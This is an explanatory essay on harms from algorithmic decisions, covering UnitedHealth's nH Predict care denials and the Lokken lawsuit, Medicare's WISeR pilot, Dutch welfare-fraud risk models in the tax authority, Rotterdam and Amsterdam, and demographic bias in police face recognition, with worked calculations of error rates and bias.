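UnitedHealth says nH Predict does not decide who gets care. According to UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), naviHealth has about 2,000 care coordinators, such as nurses and physical therapists, who can approve care but cannot deny it. They refer doubtful cases to one of about 122 medical directors, who are doctors. The directors apply Medicare's criteria to each patient and, the company says, do not rely on nH Predict. Coordinators use nH Predict to prepare for discharge and to help choose when to next review whether a patient still qualifies.

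Even on this account, the prediction could affect care, because a patient may lose coverage at each review. If doctors wrongly refused 5% of patients who still needed care at each review, the chance that such a patient would lose coverage by mistake would be 5% with one review and about 19% with four (1 − 0.95⁴). A low prediction that led to earlier and more frequent reviews would therefore cause more wrong denials, even if no doctor ever saw the prediction.

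Walter's case also conflicts with the company's description. Two days before her denial, a naviHealth medical director cited the 16.6-day estimate when asserting that she no longer met Medicare's criteria. But this happened in 2019, before UnitedHealth owned naviHealth, so it may not reflect later practice.

Denials rose after the purchase. *Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a report by the majority staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, found that UnitedHealthcare refused 10.9% of requests for post-hospital care in 2020 and 22.7% in 2022. The staff could not tell how much of the increase was due to software. UnitedHealthcare was introducing several kinds of automation at the time, and one increased denials in early tests. According to the company's minutes, denials rose in those tests because of evidence against coverage that the original reviewers had missed. This may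 be right, since a higher denial rate can mean that reviewers are catching more unjustified requests.

Later figures suggest that nH Predict is at most part of the explanation. Two members of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2026) wrote to UnitedHealthcare about new reports by the health department's inspector general on requests from June 2024. The insurer had refused 66% of requests for admission to rehabilitation hospitals, compared with an average of 41% at 16 smaller insurers. But naviHealth does not use nH Predict for rehabilitation hospitals, so the software can't have caused those refusals.

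Insurers can have a strong financial reason to refuse care even without an algorithm. The Senate staff found that CVS, another large insurer, shelved a plan to require fewer prior authorisations in 2022 because the lost savings would be "too large to move forward".

### *Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth*

Gene Lokken was 91 when he broke his leg and ankle in 2022. Potter writes that UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and that Lokken's family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died. In November 2023 his estate and others sued, alleging that UnitedHealth had used the nH Predict algorithm in place of doctors to refuse care. UnitedHealth denies this.

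In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. He let the plaintiffs pursue claims that UnitedHealth broke its contract with members, which said that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions. The case is therefore about who made the decisions, and the court will not decide whether Lokken needed more than 19 days.

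In March 2026, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota ordered UnitedHealth to hand over documents on how nH Predict works, what the company expected to gain from it, and whether its designers meant it to replace doctors' judgement (*Order on Motion to Compel Discovery*, 2026). The company also had to produce any forecasts of savings from buying naviHealth, records of how it evaluated, paid and disciplined the relevant staff, and documents from its internal AI review board.

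UnitedHealth does not have to hand over the source code, data, rules or medical guidelines behind the software, because the court did not consider them relevant to a contract claim. The plaintiffs may still learn whether staff had to follow the predictions, but will find it hard to test how often the predictions were wrong.

The latest dispute is over whether members overpaid for their insurance. The Estate of Gene B. Lokken's *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion* (2026) argues that they did, because their premiums were meant to cover a review by professionals that they did not get. UnitedHealth wants to rely on the filed-rate doctrine, which generally prevents courts from awarding damages on the ground that a price filed with a regulator was too high. On 1 September 2026 the court allowed it to add this defence and gave the plaintiffs until 14 October to name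 their experts, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Scheduling Order* (2026).

Three days later, in its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), UnitedHealth Group again denied the central allegations. It also pointed out that the court had not certified a class, which it must do before the plaintiffs can represent other members. The court had not yet ruled on whether nH Predict replaced doctors' decisions.

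### What a doctor's signature means

Cigna, another insurer, is contesting a lawsuit over a system called PxDx. According to the complaint, which Potter summarises, PxDx let Cigna's doctors reject claims in batches at a rate of about one a second. A doctor working at that speed could not have read the patients' files.

Whether a doctor needs to read every file depends on the kind of decision. Suppose an insurer never covers a certain blood test for a certain diagnosis, and its software only checks whether a claim combines the two. If the rule had no exceptions, reading every file would add little, and a doctor could reasonably approve the rule once and then inspect a sample of the results. But many medical rules have exceptions, and the reason for one may appear only in the treating doctor's notes. Patients would probably take a doctor's signature on a batch of denials to mean that the doctor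 had considered their case, when it would show only that the doctor had accepted the rule.

Some states now require individual judgement when insurers deny care. California's Physicians Make Decisions Act, in force since January 2025, allows only a licensed physician or another qualified health professional to deny care as medically unnecessary. It also prohibits insurers from using AI tools that rely solely on data about a group of patients. An Arizona law that took effect in mid-2026 requires a medical director to review each such denial individually and exercise independent judgement.

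These laws would rule out signing medical-necessity denials in batches. They would do less to protect patients whose doctor opens every file but works under pressure to agree with the software. They also offer little help to people like Lokken, because federal law overrides most state regulation of Medicare Advantage plans.

### How many denials are wrong

As at the cleaner's agency, the reversal rate covers only the decisions that people appealed. Out of every 1,000 Medicare Advantage denials in 2023, that was about 120. If 80% of those appeals succeeded, 96 denials were wrong by the standard of the people who heard the appeals. Nobody looked again at the other 880. The possible error rate therefore has a wide range:

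lowest = share appealed × share reversed = 0.12 × 0.80 = 9.6%

highest = lowest + share not appealed = 9.6% + 88% = 97.6%

Both figures depend on every appeal having reached the right result. The true rate would be close to 80% if the appealed denials were typical of the rest, but they probably aren't. Patients and doctors are more likely to contest a denial that looks clearly wrong, but some patients with strong cases are too ill or confused to appeal.

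Learning more requires examining denials whether or not the patient appealed. The federal inspector general did this for a 2022 report and found that 13% of a sample of denied requests had met Medicare's coverage rules. At that rate, 130 of every 1,000 denials would be wrong. If those 130 included all 96 successful appeals, only 34 of the 880 unappealed denials, or about 4%, would be wrong, and patients would be fairly good at choosing which denials to contest.

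That calculation is rough, because the inspector general's sample came from 2019 and the two measures use different standards. An appeal may succeed because the doctor sends a record the insurer had not seen, so the first decision may have been reasonable on the evidence available. The overlap could therefore be smaller, with more wrong denials among the 880. Still, 13% is a much better guide to the error rate than 80%. At that rate, about 416,000 of the 3.2 million denials in 2023 would have been for care that Medicare covers.

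Press reports and social media posts often attribute a "90% error rate" to nH Predict. That figure comes from the Lokken complaint, which alleges that about 90% of appealed denials were reversed but that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. At that rate, 1,000 denials would lead to two appeals. By the same method as above, the error rate could be anywhere from 0.18% to 99.98%, so the 90% figure is almost useless for judging the software.

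A reversal rate can still reveal something about the appeals process. The inspector general found that UnitedHealthcare reversed 99.7% of appealed refusals to admit patients to nursing homes. Careful reviewers deciding difficult cases should have been right in more than three of every 1,000 appealed cases, so the first reviews may have been careless. Or the insurer may find it cheaper to give way whenever someone objects. Either way, the outcome for patients depended largely on whether anyone appealed. The figure is not evidence against nH Predict, because the company says that coordinators stopped using it for admission requests in May 2023, a year before these decisions.

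### Why so few patients appeal

Dolores Millam broke her leg in 2020, and her doctor told her to keep her weight off it for at least six weeks. The nH Predict algorithm estimated that she would need 15 days in a nursing home. A few days after that period ended, she received notice at 4 p.m. on a Friday that UnitedHealthcare had stopped paying. She still needed a mechanical hoist to get out of bed. Her daughter said she made 100 phone calls to find out why payment had stopped and where her mother could go.

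Medicare's appeals process has five stages. The insurer hears the first appeal and an outside reviewer hears the second, and Millam lost both. She stayed in the nursing home until late October and ran up a bill of almost $40,000. In November a judge ruled that the insurer had given no good reason for refusing to pay and must cover the whole stay. If she had given up after the second stage, her denial would have counted as correct in the statistics.

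Few families can risk $40,000 on the outcome of an appeal, and some patients do not have time to wait for a decision. The chief operating officer of a New York hospice told Ross and Herman that people with three months to live face a process lasting up to two and a half years, and "the appeal outlasts the beneficiary". Patients may also not know what they are arguing against. A Wisconsin lawyer who represents patients for free said she often saw the algorithm's report only after filing a legal complaint. naviHealth said it routinely shared the findings, though not necessarily the report itself, with doctors and patients.

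The low number of appeals weakens the insurer's financial reason to get the first decision right. If it refuses care costing $10,000, and later has to pay in 9.6% of cases, it saves an average of

$10,000 × (1 − 0.12 × 0.80) = $9,040

per denial, before the cost of handling appeals. The saving would be the same if every one of the denials were wrong. Regulators and bad publicity may deter an insurer, but appeals at this rate barely do.

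Senate staff found that in December 2022 a UnitedHealthcare working group discussed using machine learning to predict which denials patients would appeal and which appeals would succeed. An insurer could use such predictions to correct weak denials before sending them, or to identify patients who would not appeal.

### Medicare's own experiment with AI review

Traditional Medicare has rarely required prior authorisation. In January 2026 the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, began testing prior authorisation with AI in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. The pilot, called WISeR, covers treatments such as spinal injections for pain, implanted nerve stimulators, and skin substitutes for wounds that will not heal. A private technology company reviews the requests in each state.

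The government argues that Medicare wastes money on treatments that don't help patients and sometimes harm them. CMS's *Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model Request for Applications* (2025) cites an estimate that traditional Medicare spent between $1.9 billion and $5.8 billion in 2022 on services that had little or no benefit, or whose risks outweighed their benefits. The agency also has encouraging evidence from an earlier programme that required prior authorisation for repeated non-emergency ambulance journeys. An evaluation found no increase in emergency care, hospital admissions or deaths, although some patients were refused transport.

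Medicare's spending on skin substitutes grew from $510 million in 2019 to $10.3 billion in 2024, according to *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare’s New WISeR Model* (2026), an analysis by the health policy research organisation KFF. But most of the increase came from higher prices, which prior authorisation doesn't lower. The average cost of a treatment rose from $2,300 to $21,200. CMS has separately introduced a fixed nationwide rate, which it expects to cut spending on skin substitutes by nearly 90% in 2026. Most patients affected by WISeR will be seeking other treatments, mainly for pain.

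Critics object mainly to how CMS pays the companies. Each receives a percentage of the spending it averts instead of an ordinary contract fee. Officially, only unnecessary or uncovered treatment counts towards the savings, so a company should earn nothing by refusing care that a patient needs, but this works only if someone detects the wrongful refusal.

A company that receives 10% of the cost of the care it refuses would earn $1,720 by wrongly refusing a $17,200 nerve stimulator, if the refusal stands. If nine in ten wrong refusals stand, the expected gain is $1,548. If audits caught one wrong refusal in 20, the penalty for each one caught would have to be about $31,000 to cancel that gain ($1,548 ÷ 0.05). CMS says it will audit the companies' decisions, and it can reduce their payments or remove them from the pilot. Whether these penalties are enough to offset the gain depends on how many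 wrong refusals the audits find.

CMS also requires a human clinician to review a request before the company denies it. This review seems to have changed many outcomes in Texas. The Medicare Policy Initiative's *CMS’s WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination* (2026) cites a *Washington Post* report that about 62% of requests there were approved at first, and 84% after physicians had reviewed the rest. Physicians therefore approved 22 of every 38 requests that had failed at first, or 58%, whereas they would have approved none if they had simply signed whatever the software produced.

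More than one request in five was approved only after a second look, which may have delayed treatment. The final approval rate was also lower than in Medicare Advantage plans, where it often exceeds 90%. CMS chose services that it suspected doctors were overusing, so the lower rate doesn't show that the Texas reviewers were too strict. The figures also cover only a short period in one state.

CMS says that patients and doctors keep the right to appeal a denied claim, but a claim exists only once the doctor has provided the treatment and billed for it. If a request for advance approval is refused, the doctor can resubmit it, but to reach a formal appeal, the doctor must first treat the patient without knowing whether Medicare will pay. Many doctors would presumably decline to do that with an implant costing $17,200.

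In May 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded that the WISeR pilot counts as a rule under the Congressional Review Act. Agencies must submit such rules to Congress before they take effect, and Congress can repeal them through a faster procedure that prevents a Senate minority from blocking the vote. Democrats introduced repeal resolutions later that month, with a deadline of 11 July for using that procedure. President Trump, whose administration launched the pilot, would also have to sign the repeal. CMS has scheduled the pilot to run until the end of 2031 and may add more treatments and states.

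## Dutch welfare-fraud scores

The nH Predict algorithm may have learned from nursing-home stays that insurers had cut short. Software that predicts benefit fraud often has a similar weakness, because its training data come from past investigations and contain little about people investigators chose not to check. The Dutch tax authority and the cities of Rotterdam and Amsterdam all built models on such records. Amsterdam built its model after a national scandal over the tax authority's treatment of parents, and tried hard not to repeat it.

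### The tax authority's risk model

The Dutch government pays part of the cost of registered childcare for parents who work or study. The tax authority pays this benefit in advance and calculates the final entitlement later. In 2013 it began scoring applications with a "risk classification model". Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) explains how the model worked, drawing on a parliamentary inquiry and a 2020 report by the Dutch Data Protection Authority.

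The model's developers compared past applications that officials had judged correct with those judged incorrect. The model had several dozen risk factors, each worth one or more points. The software added up an applicant's points, approved low-risk applications automatically and sent those with the highest scores to an official. It could also adjust its scoring as new results came in, without a programmer rewriting it.

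One factor was whether the applicant had Dutch citizenship. Suppose two parents submit applications that are identical except for citizenship. Each has 60 points from everything else, lacking Dutch citizenship adds 10, and officials review anyone above 65. Only the foreign parent faces a review. The government told Amnesty that considering citizenship did not make nationality a risk factor. The model did not distinguish Turks from Germans, but it still scored people differently according to whether they were Dutch.

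Amnesty accepts that a state may sometimes consider nationality when deciding who is entitled to a benefit. The tax authority instead used nationality to predict who would make a mistake, which is much harder to justify. The Data Protection Authority found this unlawful and discriminatory, and fined the tax authority €2.75 million in December 2021.

The reviewing official did not know why the model had given an application a high score. An official who knew that citizenship had been the deciding factor might have discounted the score, but one who saw only a high-risk case could easily have assumed that something was wrong and kept looking for it. The official could then label the parent a fraudster over even a small error. The authority also suspended payments as soon as the model selected a case, so even parents whom the official later cleared went without them during the review.

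The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights analysed all childcare benefit applications from 2014 and 2018. It found that parents of foreign descent were on average up to twice as likely to be selected for checks as parents of Dutch descent, according to NL Times' *Ethnically diverse parents targeted far more often* (2022). The citizenship factor can't account for the whole difference, since many people of foreign descent are Dutch citizens.

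Officials also singled out foreigners without using the model, so removing it would not have stopped those investigations. After an alert about possible fraud by 120 to 150 Ghanaian nationals, they investigated all 6,047 applicants of that nationality. Even if all 150 had committed fraud, they would have made up 2.5% of the group.

### A year's benefit for a small fault

According to Amnesty, a minor mistake was enough for the authority to reclaim all the benefit it had paid a parent. The mistake could be a missing signature on the childcare contract, or a late or incomplete payment of the parent's share of the cost.

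Consider a mother on a low income whose childcare costs €12,000 a year. The state covers 96%, or €11,520, and she must pay the other €480. She pays only €400. If the authority recalculated her benefit from the €11,920 that the nursery actually received, she would owe

€11,520 − 0.96 × €11,920 = €76.80.

Under the all-or-nothing rule, the mother owes €11,520, 150 times as much. A high-earning family, for whom the state covers 33.3%, would owe about €4,000 for the same fault, so the rule was harshest on those least able to pay. The authority automatically gave alleged fraudsters who owed more than €3,000 a second label, "deliberate intent or gross negligence", which barred them from repaying in instalments. The mother would also have received this label if an official had labelled her a fraudster.

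Parents who asked what they had done wrong often got no answer. Appeals did little to help those who really had missed a payment, because the country's highest administrative court upheld the all-or-nothing approach until October 2019. The parliamentary inquiry's report, *Unprecedented Injustice* (2020), criticised the courts as well as the tax authority, ministers and Parliament. The government resigned in January 2021.

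The rule also affected what a model could learn. If an application with a missing signature counts as incorrect, just like one with a forged invoice, the software learns to recognise people who have trouble with forms, such as those who read Dutch poorly. Fraud detection also had to recover enough money to cover its own costs, and money wrongly taken from honest people counted towards the total, as with Michigan's fines.

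### Who counts as a victim

The government has spent years trying to identify the people it wronged. By the end of 2025, 69,577 people had applied for compensation and the government had recognised 43,753 parents as victims, according to the Dutch Ministry of Finance's *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen* (2026), a progress report on the compensation scheme. These parents received an average of about €40,400 each, with a minimum of €30,000. About a third of them did not qualify at a quick initial check and were recognised only after officials reviewed each year in detail and heard the parent's account.

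Many parents are also claiming for further losses, such as a home or a business. In the Dutch Ministry of Finance's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2026), the responsible state secretary, Sandra Palmen, told Parliament that there were more than 20,000 of these claims by June 2026 and that she expected about 26,000 in all. The government wants to settle them by the end of 2027. But the foundation that most parents choose to handle their claim was completing around 300 a month in September and needed to complete at least 675, according to Dagblad010's *Vertraging dreigt bij toeslagenherstel, Palmen grijpt weer in* (2026). A month later, Dagblad010's *Geïrriteerde Kamer wil concrete actie sneller toeslagenherstel* (2026) reported that the government was likely to miss its target and that a year's delay would cost about €200 million.

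In June 2026 the newspaper NRC reported, citing seven sources and internal documents, that at least 20,000 of the compensated parents had not been victims (summarised in NL Times, *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say*, 2026). The government had treated these parents as victims because the tax authority seemed to have stopped their benefit without writing to them first. Records that officials were not allowed to use showed that it had written to many of them, and a government audit later found those records accurate.

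Palmen called the report incorrect and incomplete. She argued that the records show only that a standard letter was sent, not whether or how a parent replied. The objection is reasonable, since many Australians never saw their Robodebt letters, but it doesn't establish that all 43,753 parents were victims. She has refused to reassess everyone to find out, because parents were promised certainty. If officials can't determine who was in the wrong even with a case file and the parent's own account, the same authority's records were a poor source of examples for a fraud model.

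### Rotterdam's 315 inputs

Rotterdam used a model to decide which of its welfare recipients to investigate. Lighthouse Reports, a non-profit newsroom, spent two years trying to get the training data, model file and code for a system of this kind. In 2023, it and the magazine WIRED published their findings on Rotterdam's model. The team could run the model, whereas journalists and researchers usually have to judge such software from its effects.

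The model used 315 pieces of information about each person. Lighthouse Reports' *Inside a Fraud Prediction Algorithm*, an earlier investigation with the Dutch broadcaster VPRO, mentions addresses, hobbies and mental health history. Other inputs covered relationships and the languages people spoke. Some inputs were caseworkers' impressions of a person, so the seemingly objective model relied partly on the opinions it was supposed to improve on.

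Developers trained Rotterdam's model on the results of about 12,700 past investigations, using a method called gradient boosting. It starts with a small decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions that ends in a number. One branch might raise the score of a recipient who has children and has moved house recently. Each later tree is built to correct the errors left by the trees before it. The model had 500 trees, and the risk score was the sum of their results. With so many trees, the effect of any one answer depends on the others, so even an experienced caseworker could not work out the score by hand.

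The journalists could change a characteristic in a person's record and see how the score changed. They wrote in a WIRED article, reprinted by the Rainforest Journalism Fund, that being a parent, a woman, young or not fluent in Dutch raised the score. They concluded that the model discriminated by gender and ethnicity. It could do so without ethnicity as an input, because poor Dutch can act as a proxy for it.

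A group might score higher because its files contain more faults, so a higher score alone doesn't prove an error. But Rotterdam had little basis for many of its scores. If 1% of the people in the training data have a certain trait, the model has about 127 examples to learn from. If a second, unrelated trait is equally rare, only about one person is likely to have both. People have dozens of uncommon traits, and for many combinations of them the data contained no comparable case.

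Rotterdam told Lighthouse Reports that it had never run code designed to test whether the model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups. But according to the Pulitzer Center, the city's contractor, the consultancy Accenture, had promised "unbiased citizen outcomes", and Richard Moti, a member of the city's executive, had told an interviewer that neither the algorithm's data nor its results were biased.

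From 2018 Rotterdam automatically put thousands of welfare recipients with high scores under investigation, and hundreds lost their benefits. That total alone doesn't show that the model worked, because investigating the same number of people at random would also have found faults. The model's contribution would be the difference between the two totals. The city suspended the model in 2021, after government-backed auditors found that people could not tell whether it had flagged them and that some of its data might produce biased results.

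### How past investigations shape the next ones

Even accurate records can skew a model's scores if investigators have checked some groups more than others. For example, a city might have two districts with 10,000 welfare recipients each. In both, one in ten recipients has a fault in their file, but investigators have checked four times as many people in the northern district.

| | North | South |
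|---|---:|---:|
| Recipients | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Recipients with a fault | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Recipients investigated | 2,000 | 500 |
| Faults recorded | 200 | 50 |
| Recorded faults per 1,000 recipients | 20 | 5 |

A model that treats everyone without a recorded fault as honest will rate northerners as four times as risky. The city has staff for 2,500 investigations next year and divides them according to the scores, so it again checks 2,000 people in the north and 500 in the south. It finds another 200 faults in the north and 50 in the south. The new data seem to confirm the model, and the imbalance continues indefinitely although the districts are the same. If the city instead investigates only the people with the highest scores, all 2,500 checks may go to the north, and the city will record no faults in the south.

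Rotterdam avoided the simplest version of this mistake by training its model only on people it had investigated. In the imaginary city, this would give the right answer, because investigators found faults in 10% of the files they opened in both districts. It works only if they search equally hard everywhere:

recorded fault rate = true fault rate × share of faults that investigators find

If the true fault rate is 10% in both regions, and inspectors find 90% of the faults in the north and 50% in the south, the recorded rates are 9% and 5%, and the model will again send more inspectors north.

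The bias can also go the other way. Suppose investigators open a southern file only after a strong tip-off, and find a fault in 40% of those files. A model trained on them would greatly overestimate the risk in the south. The direction of the error depends on why investigators chose each case, which the files may not record.

Rotterdam's unequal scores could have come from any of these processes, from too few examples, or from real differences between groups. One way to find out is to investigate a random sample. If the imaginary city checked 500 people in each district with equal care, it would find about 50 faults in each and learn that the districts were alike. But it would also investigate 900 people with nothing wrong in their files, so it would need to keep the checks quick and continue everyone's payments during them.

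### Amsterdam's attempt at a fair model

Amsterdam's officials had good reasons to try again. Caseworkers decided partly on instinct which welfare applications to investigate, and many investigations found nothing wrong. A better method could spare honest applicants an intrusive investigation and catch mistakes before the city paid out money that people would later have to return. Paul de Koning, a consultant on the project, regarded the new system, Smart Check, as progress towards fairer and more transparent welfare, according to an article reprinted by the Rainforest Journalism Fund. The digital-rights advocate Hans de Zwart thought it endangered the rights of people on welfare in ways that no technical change could fix.

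The city let Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review (2025) and the Dutch newspaper Trouw examine several versions of the model and data on real applications. It had chosen an explainable boosting machine, which also builds its score from many small trees but keeps the contribution of each characteristic separate. A caseworker could therefore see how much an applicant's savings and previous addresses had each added to her score, which the Dutch tax officials never could. Smart Check used only 15 characteristics and left out gender, nationality and age.

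The model was not given applicants' nationality, but other data could still partly reveal it. For example, people who have recently arrived in a country may have moved house more often, so the number of addresses can partly indicate a migrant background. The model was also trained on about 3,400 earlier investigations, and could reproduce any bias in how caseworkers had chosen or judged them. When the city tested the first version, the model was more likely to wrongly flag applicants from migrant backgrounds.

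The city wanted the burden of wrong flags to fall equally on different groups. This is a sensible aim, because an unnecessary investigation is the main harm such a system does to honest people. The burden is also practical to measure as a share of each group's applicants, since the city only needs to investigate the people it has flagged. Another reasonable definition of fairness is that the same share of flags should be wrong in each group. Suppose the software wrongly flags 90 of every 1,000 applicants in each of two groups, and rightly flags 100 in the first and 50 in the second. The burden is equal, but 47% of the flags in the first group are wrong, compared with 64% in the second. If applicants in one group really do make mistakes more often, a model usually can't meet both standards.

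To reduce the bias, the city reweighted the training data, which means that some past cases counted for more than others while the model was learning. A common formula is

weight = number of cases expected if group and outcome were unrelated ÷ actual number of cases.

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 past investigations, 400 are of migrants and 600 are of other applicants, and each group has 240 cases with faults. The fault rate is 60% for migrants, 40% for the others and 48% overall. If background and faults were unrelated, 48% of the 400 migrants, or 192, would have faults. Each migrant with a fault therefore gets a weight of 192 ÷ 240, or 0.8, and each of the other applicants with a fault gets 288 ÷ 240, or 1.2. Cases without a fault get weights of 1.3 for migrants and about 0.87 for the others. These weights give both groups a fault rate of 48%, so characteristics that merely identify migrants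 become less useful to the model for predicting faults.

Amsterdam's reweighting followed the same principle. It seemed to work, because in tests the new version wrongly flagged Dutch and non-Dutch applicants at about the same rate. Internal tests also suggested the model was better than caseworkers at identifying applications that needed investigation.

### Why the pilot failed

In 2023 the city tried Smart Check on about 1,600 real applications. The bias returned in a different form, with the model wrongly flagging women and Dutch nationals more often than men and foreigners. Rainforest Journalism Fund's *Inside Amsterdam's 'Responsible' Algorithm* (2025) says the city abandoned the system because of its remaining biases, including the one against women. MIT Technology Review adds that the team had found it neither fair nor effective. Officials could no longer assure applicants that the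 model did not discriminate, and without better detection they had little reason to risk discrimination.

Reweighting can fail in this way for several reasons. It balances the groups in the old data, but new applicants may differ from the people caseworkers previously investigated. Balancing the data by nationality does not balance them by gender, and may widen the gender gap. And if a caseworker recorded an honest misunderstanding as a serious fault, reweighting does not correct the record.

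Chance may also have played a part, because a pilot of this size can't measure moderate differences well. Suppose it included 800 women and 800 men, and the model wrongly flagged 104 of the women and 80 of the men. The gap would be 3 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly zero to 6. It could be due to chance or to a serious bias, and the city would have to put many more people through the system to find out which. The equal rates in the earlier tests may likewise have been partly luck.

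Caseworkers may be biased too, and ending the pilot left them to choose whom to investigate without making their judgment any fairer. The tax officials who pursued every Ghanaian applicant did not need a model to do it. To compare caseworkers fairly with Smart Check, the city would have to let both screen the same applications, then investigate everyone either had flagged and a random sample of the rest, without telling the investigators who had flagged whom. Amsterdam found the bias in Smart Check's first version by testing it, but a caseworker's instinct is harder to test.

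## Face recognition and wrongful arrests

Amsterdam found it hard to judge Smart Check because nobody knew for certain which applicants had done something wrong. Face recognition software is easier to test, since researchers can photograph volunteers and know who is in every picture. These tests show that some of the software police use makes far more mistakes about some groups than others. Police forces say officers check every match before acting on it. Detroit's officers did some checking and still arrested three people the software had wrongly matched.

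### How a face search works

Police usually start with a picture of an unknown suspect, called a probe image, from a security camera, phone or video doorbell. A neural network converts the face into a list of numbers called a template. Developers train the network on several photos of each of many people, adjusting it until two photos of the same person produce similar templates and photos of different people produce dissimilar ones. The individual numbers rarely correspond to anything a person could name, such as the width of a nose.

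The software then compares this template with the template of every photo in a gallery, which may contain police custody photos or driving-licence pictures. A common measure of similarity treats the two lists, **a** and **b**, as arrows and calculates the cosine of the angle between them:

similarity = (**a** · **b**) ÷ (length of **a** × length of **b**)

The score is 1 if the two faces' arrows point the same way and close to 0 if the faces have little in common. Manufacturers use different scales, so a score of 0.8 from one product can't be compared with 0.8 from another.

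Police can ask for every photo that scores above a threshold, a fixed number of the best matches, or a combination of the two. A search without a threshold always returns candidates, even if the culprit's photo is not in the gallery and every candidate is therefore innocent of the crime.

The size of the gallery matters as much as the accuracy of each comparison. The false match rate is the share of comparisons between two different people that score above the threshold. A rate of 1 in 100,000 sounds tiny, but in a gallery of one million photos it produces

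1,000,000 × 1/100,000 = 10 false candidates per search.

If the false match rate is ten times higher for the suspect's group, the same search produces about 100 false matches. This assumes that the higher rate applies to the whole gallery. Most false matches are between people of the same sex and ethnicity, so the real number depends on how many people in the gallery share the suspect's. Britain's Police National Database holds about 19 million custody photos. Software searching all of them would need a false match rate of about 1 in 1.9 billion to keep the chance of any false match down to 1%.

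### Why error rates differ between groups

If the training images include few people from a group, the network learns to distinguish members of that group less well. Their templates end up closer together, so two strangers from the group tend to get a higher similarity score than two strangers from a well-represented group. Police apply the same score threshold to everyone despite this difference.

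A small difference between groups in average scores can cause a large difference in false matches. Suppose the scores for pairs of strangers in a well-represented group follow a bell curve with an average of 0.40 and a standard deviation of 0.10. About 1 pair in 32,000 will score above a threshold of 0.80. If another group has an average of 0.45 and the same spread, about 1 pair in 4,300 will. The shift of 0.05 multiplies false matches by about seven because the threshold is at the far end of the curve, where the number of pairs falls steeply.

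A threshold of 0.85 for the second group would equalise the false match rates, but the software would then miss more of that group's true matches. It would also have to classify every face by ethnicity first, which would introduce new errors and which many people would find objectionable. Besides training data, the camera could also cause the disparity, because a camera that underexposes dark skin loses detail that no algorithm can recover.

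### Tests from 2018 to 2025

Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru brought the problem to wide attention with *Gender Shades* (2018), which tested three commercial programs that guess a person's sex from a photo. The programs misclassified at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men but up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women. Guessing someone's sex is a different task from finding them in a gallery of photos, so the study could not show how police searches performed. But it prompted NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, to examine demographic differences in face recognition, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*.

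NIST's December 2019 study found that when algorithms compared two photos to decide whether they showed the same person, false matches were often 10 to 100 times as common for Asian and African American faces as for white ones. Algorithms that searched a gallery of photos usually had similar gaps. But some highly accurate search algorithms had no detectable gap in false matches, according to a passage of the study reprinted by Explore AI Ethics (2019). NIST concluded that anyone operating such a system needed to know how their own algorithm performed.

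NIST's *FRTE Demographics* has a table, updated in March 2025, that shows how the error rates of individual algorithms vary by age, sex and race. Biometric Update reports that NIST's tests recorded improvements in the products of Cognitec, whose software searches the British police database, but the police were still using a version from 2020.

Britain's National Physical Laboratory tested that version for the Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing, which published the results in December 2025. According to the laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), researchers photographed 401 volunteers, mostly actors and extras, with some police cadets, and searched for them in a gallery of about 180,000 photos. Nearly all of these were real custody photos, with equal numbers of Asian, Black and white men and women. When a volunteer's photo was in the gallery and there was no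 threshold, the software ranked it first in 3,510 of 3,513 searches.

The laboratory also ran 3,914 searches for volunteers whose photos were not in the gallery, so any candidate was wrong. The first two columns below show how often these searches produced a false candidate. The last column shows how often the software found people who were in the gallery, at a strict threshold that produced no false candidates.

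| Person in the probe image | False candidate, threshold 0.70 | False candidate, threshold 0.80 | Right person found, threshold 0.90 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Black women | 71.6% | 9.9% | 90.1% |
| Black men | 26.8% | 0.4% | 83.0% |
| Asian women | 48.0% | 3.0% | 96.9% |
| Asian men | 38.6% | 5.3% | 99.0% |
| White women | 14.9% | 0.1% | 92.1% |
| White men | 8.4% | 0.0% | 90.5% |
| Everyone | 32.6% | 2.7% | 91.9% |

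At a threshold of 0.80, a search for a Black woman was almost 100 times as likely to produce a false candidate as a search for a white woman. The sample included only 60 Black women, so their true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 5% to 15%, but even 5% would be far above the rate for white women. Ethnicity alone doesn't describe the pattern, because Black men had a much lower rate than Asian men at this threshold, and people over 41 had a much lower rate than younger adults.

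False candidates harm people in the gallery who look like the unknown person in the probe image, because they may become suspects. The laboratory estimated the demographic makeup of these false candidates if police searched for each group in proportion to its share of arrests. At a threshold of 0.70, Asian men would make up 27% of top-ranked false candidates, although they accounted for about 7% of the arrests. White men would make up 29%, compared with 69% of the arrests. The real database presumably contains a larger share of white men than the balanced test gallery, so the real imbalance is probably smaller.

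In other respects the test was easier for the software than police work is. The volunteers' photos were mostly sharp and well posed, and the national database is about 100 times the size of the test gallery, so the software has many more chances to find a lookalike there.

### The dispute over the police threshold

The Home Office knew about the bias long before it published the results. *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* reports on documents that Wilding and Boffey obtained from the National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates the country's forces. Police chiefs learned in September 2024 that the software was more likely to suggest wrong matches for women, Black people and anyone aged 40 or under. The council ordered a higher match threshold, which greatly reduced the bias. A month later it reversed the order because forces complained that they were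 getting fewer leads. The share of searches that produced a potential match had dropped from 56% to 14%.

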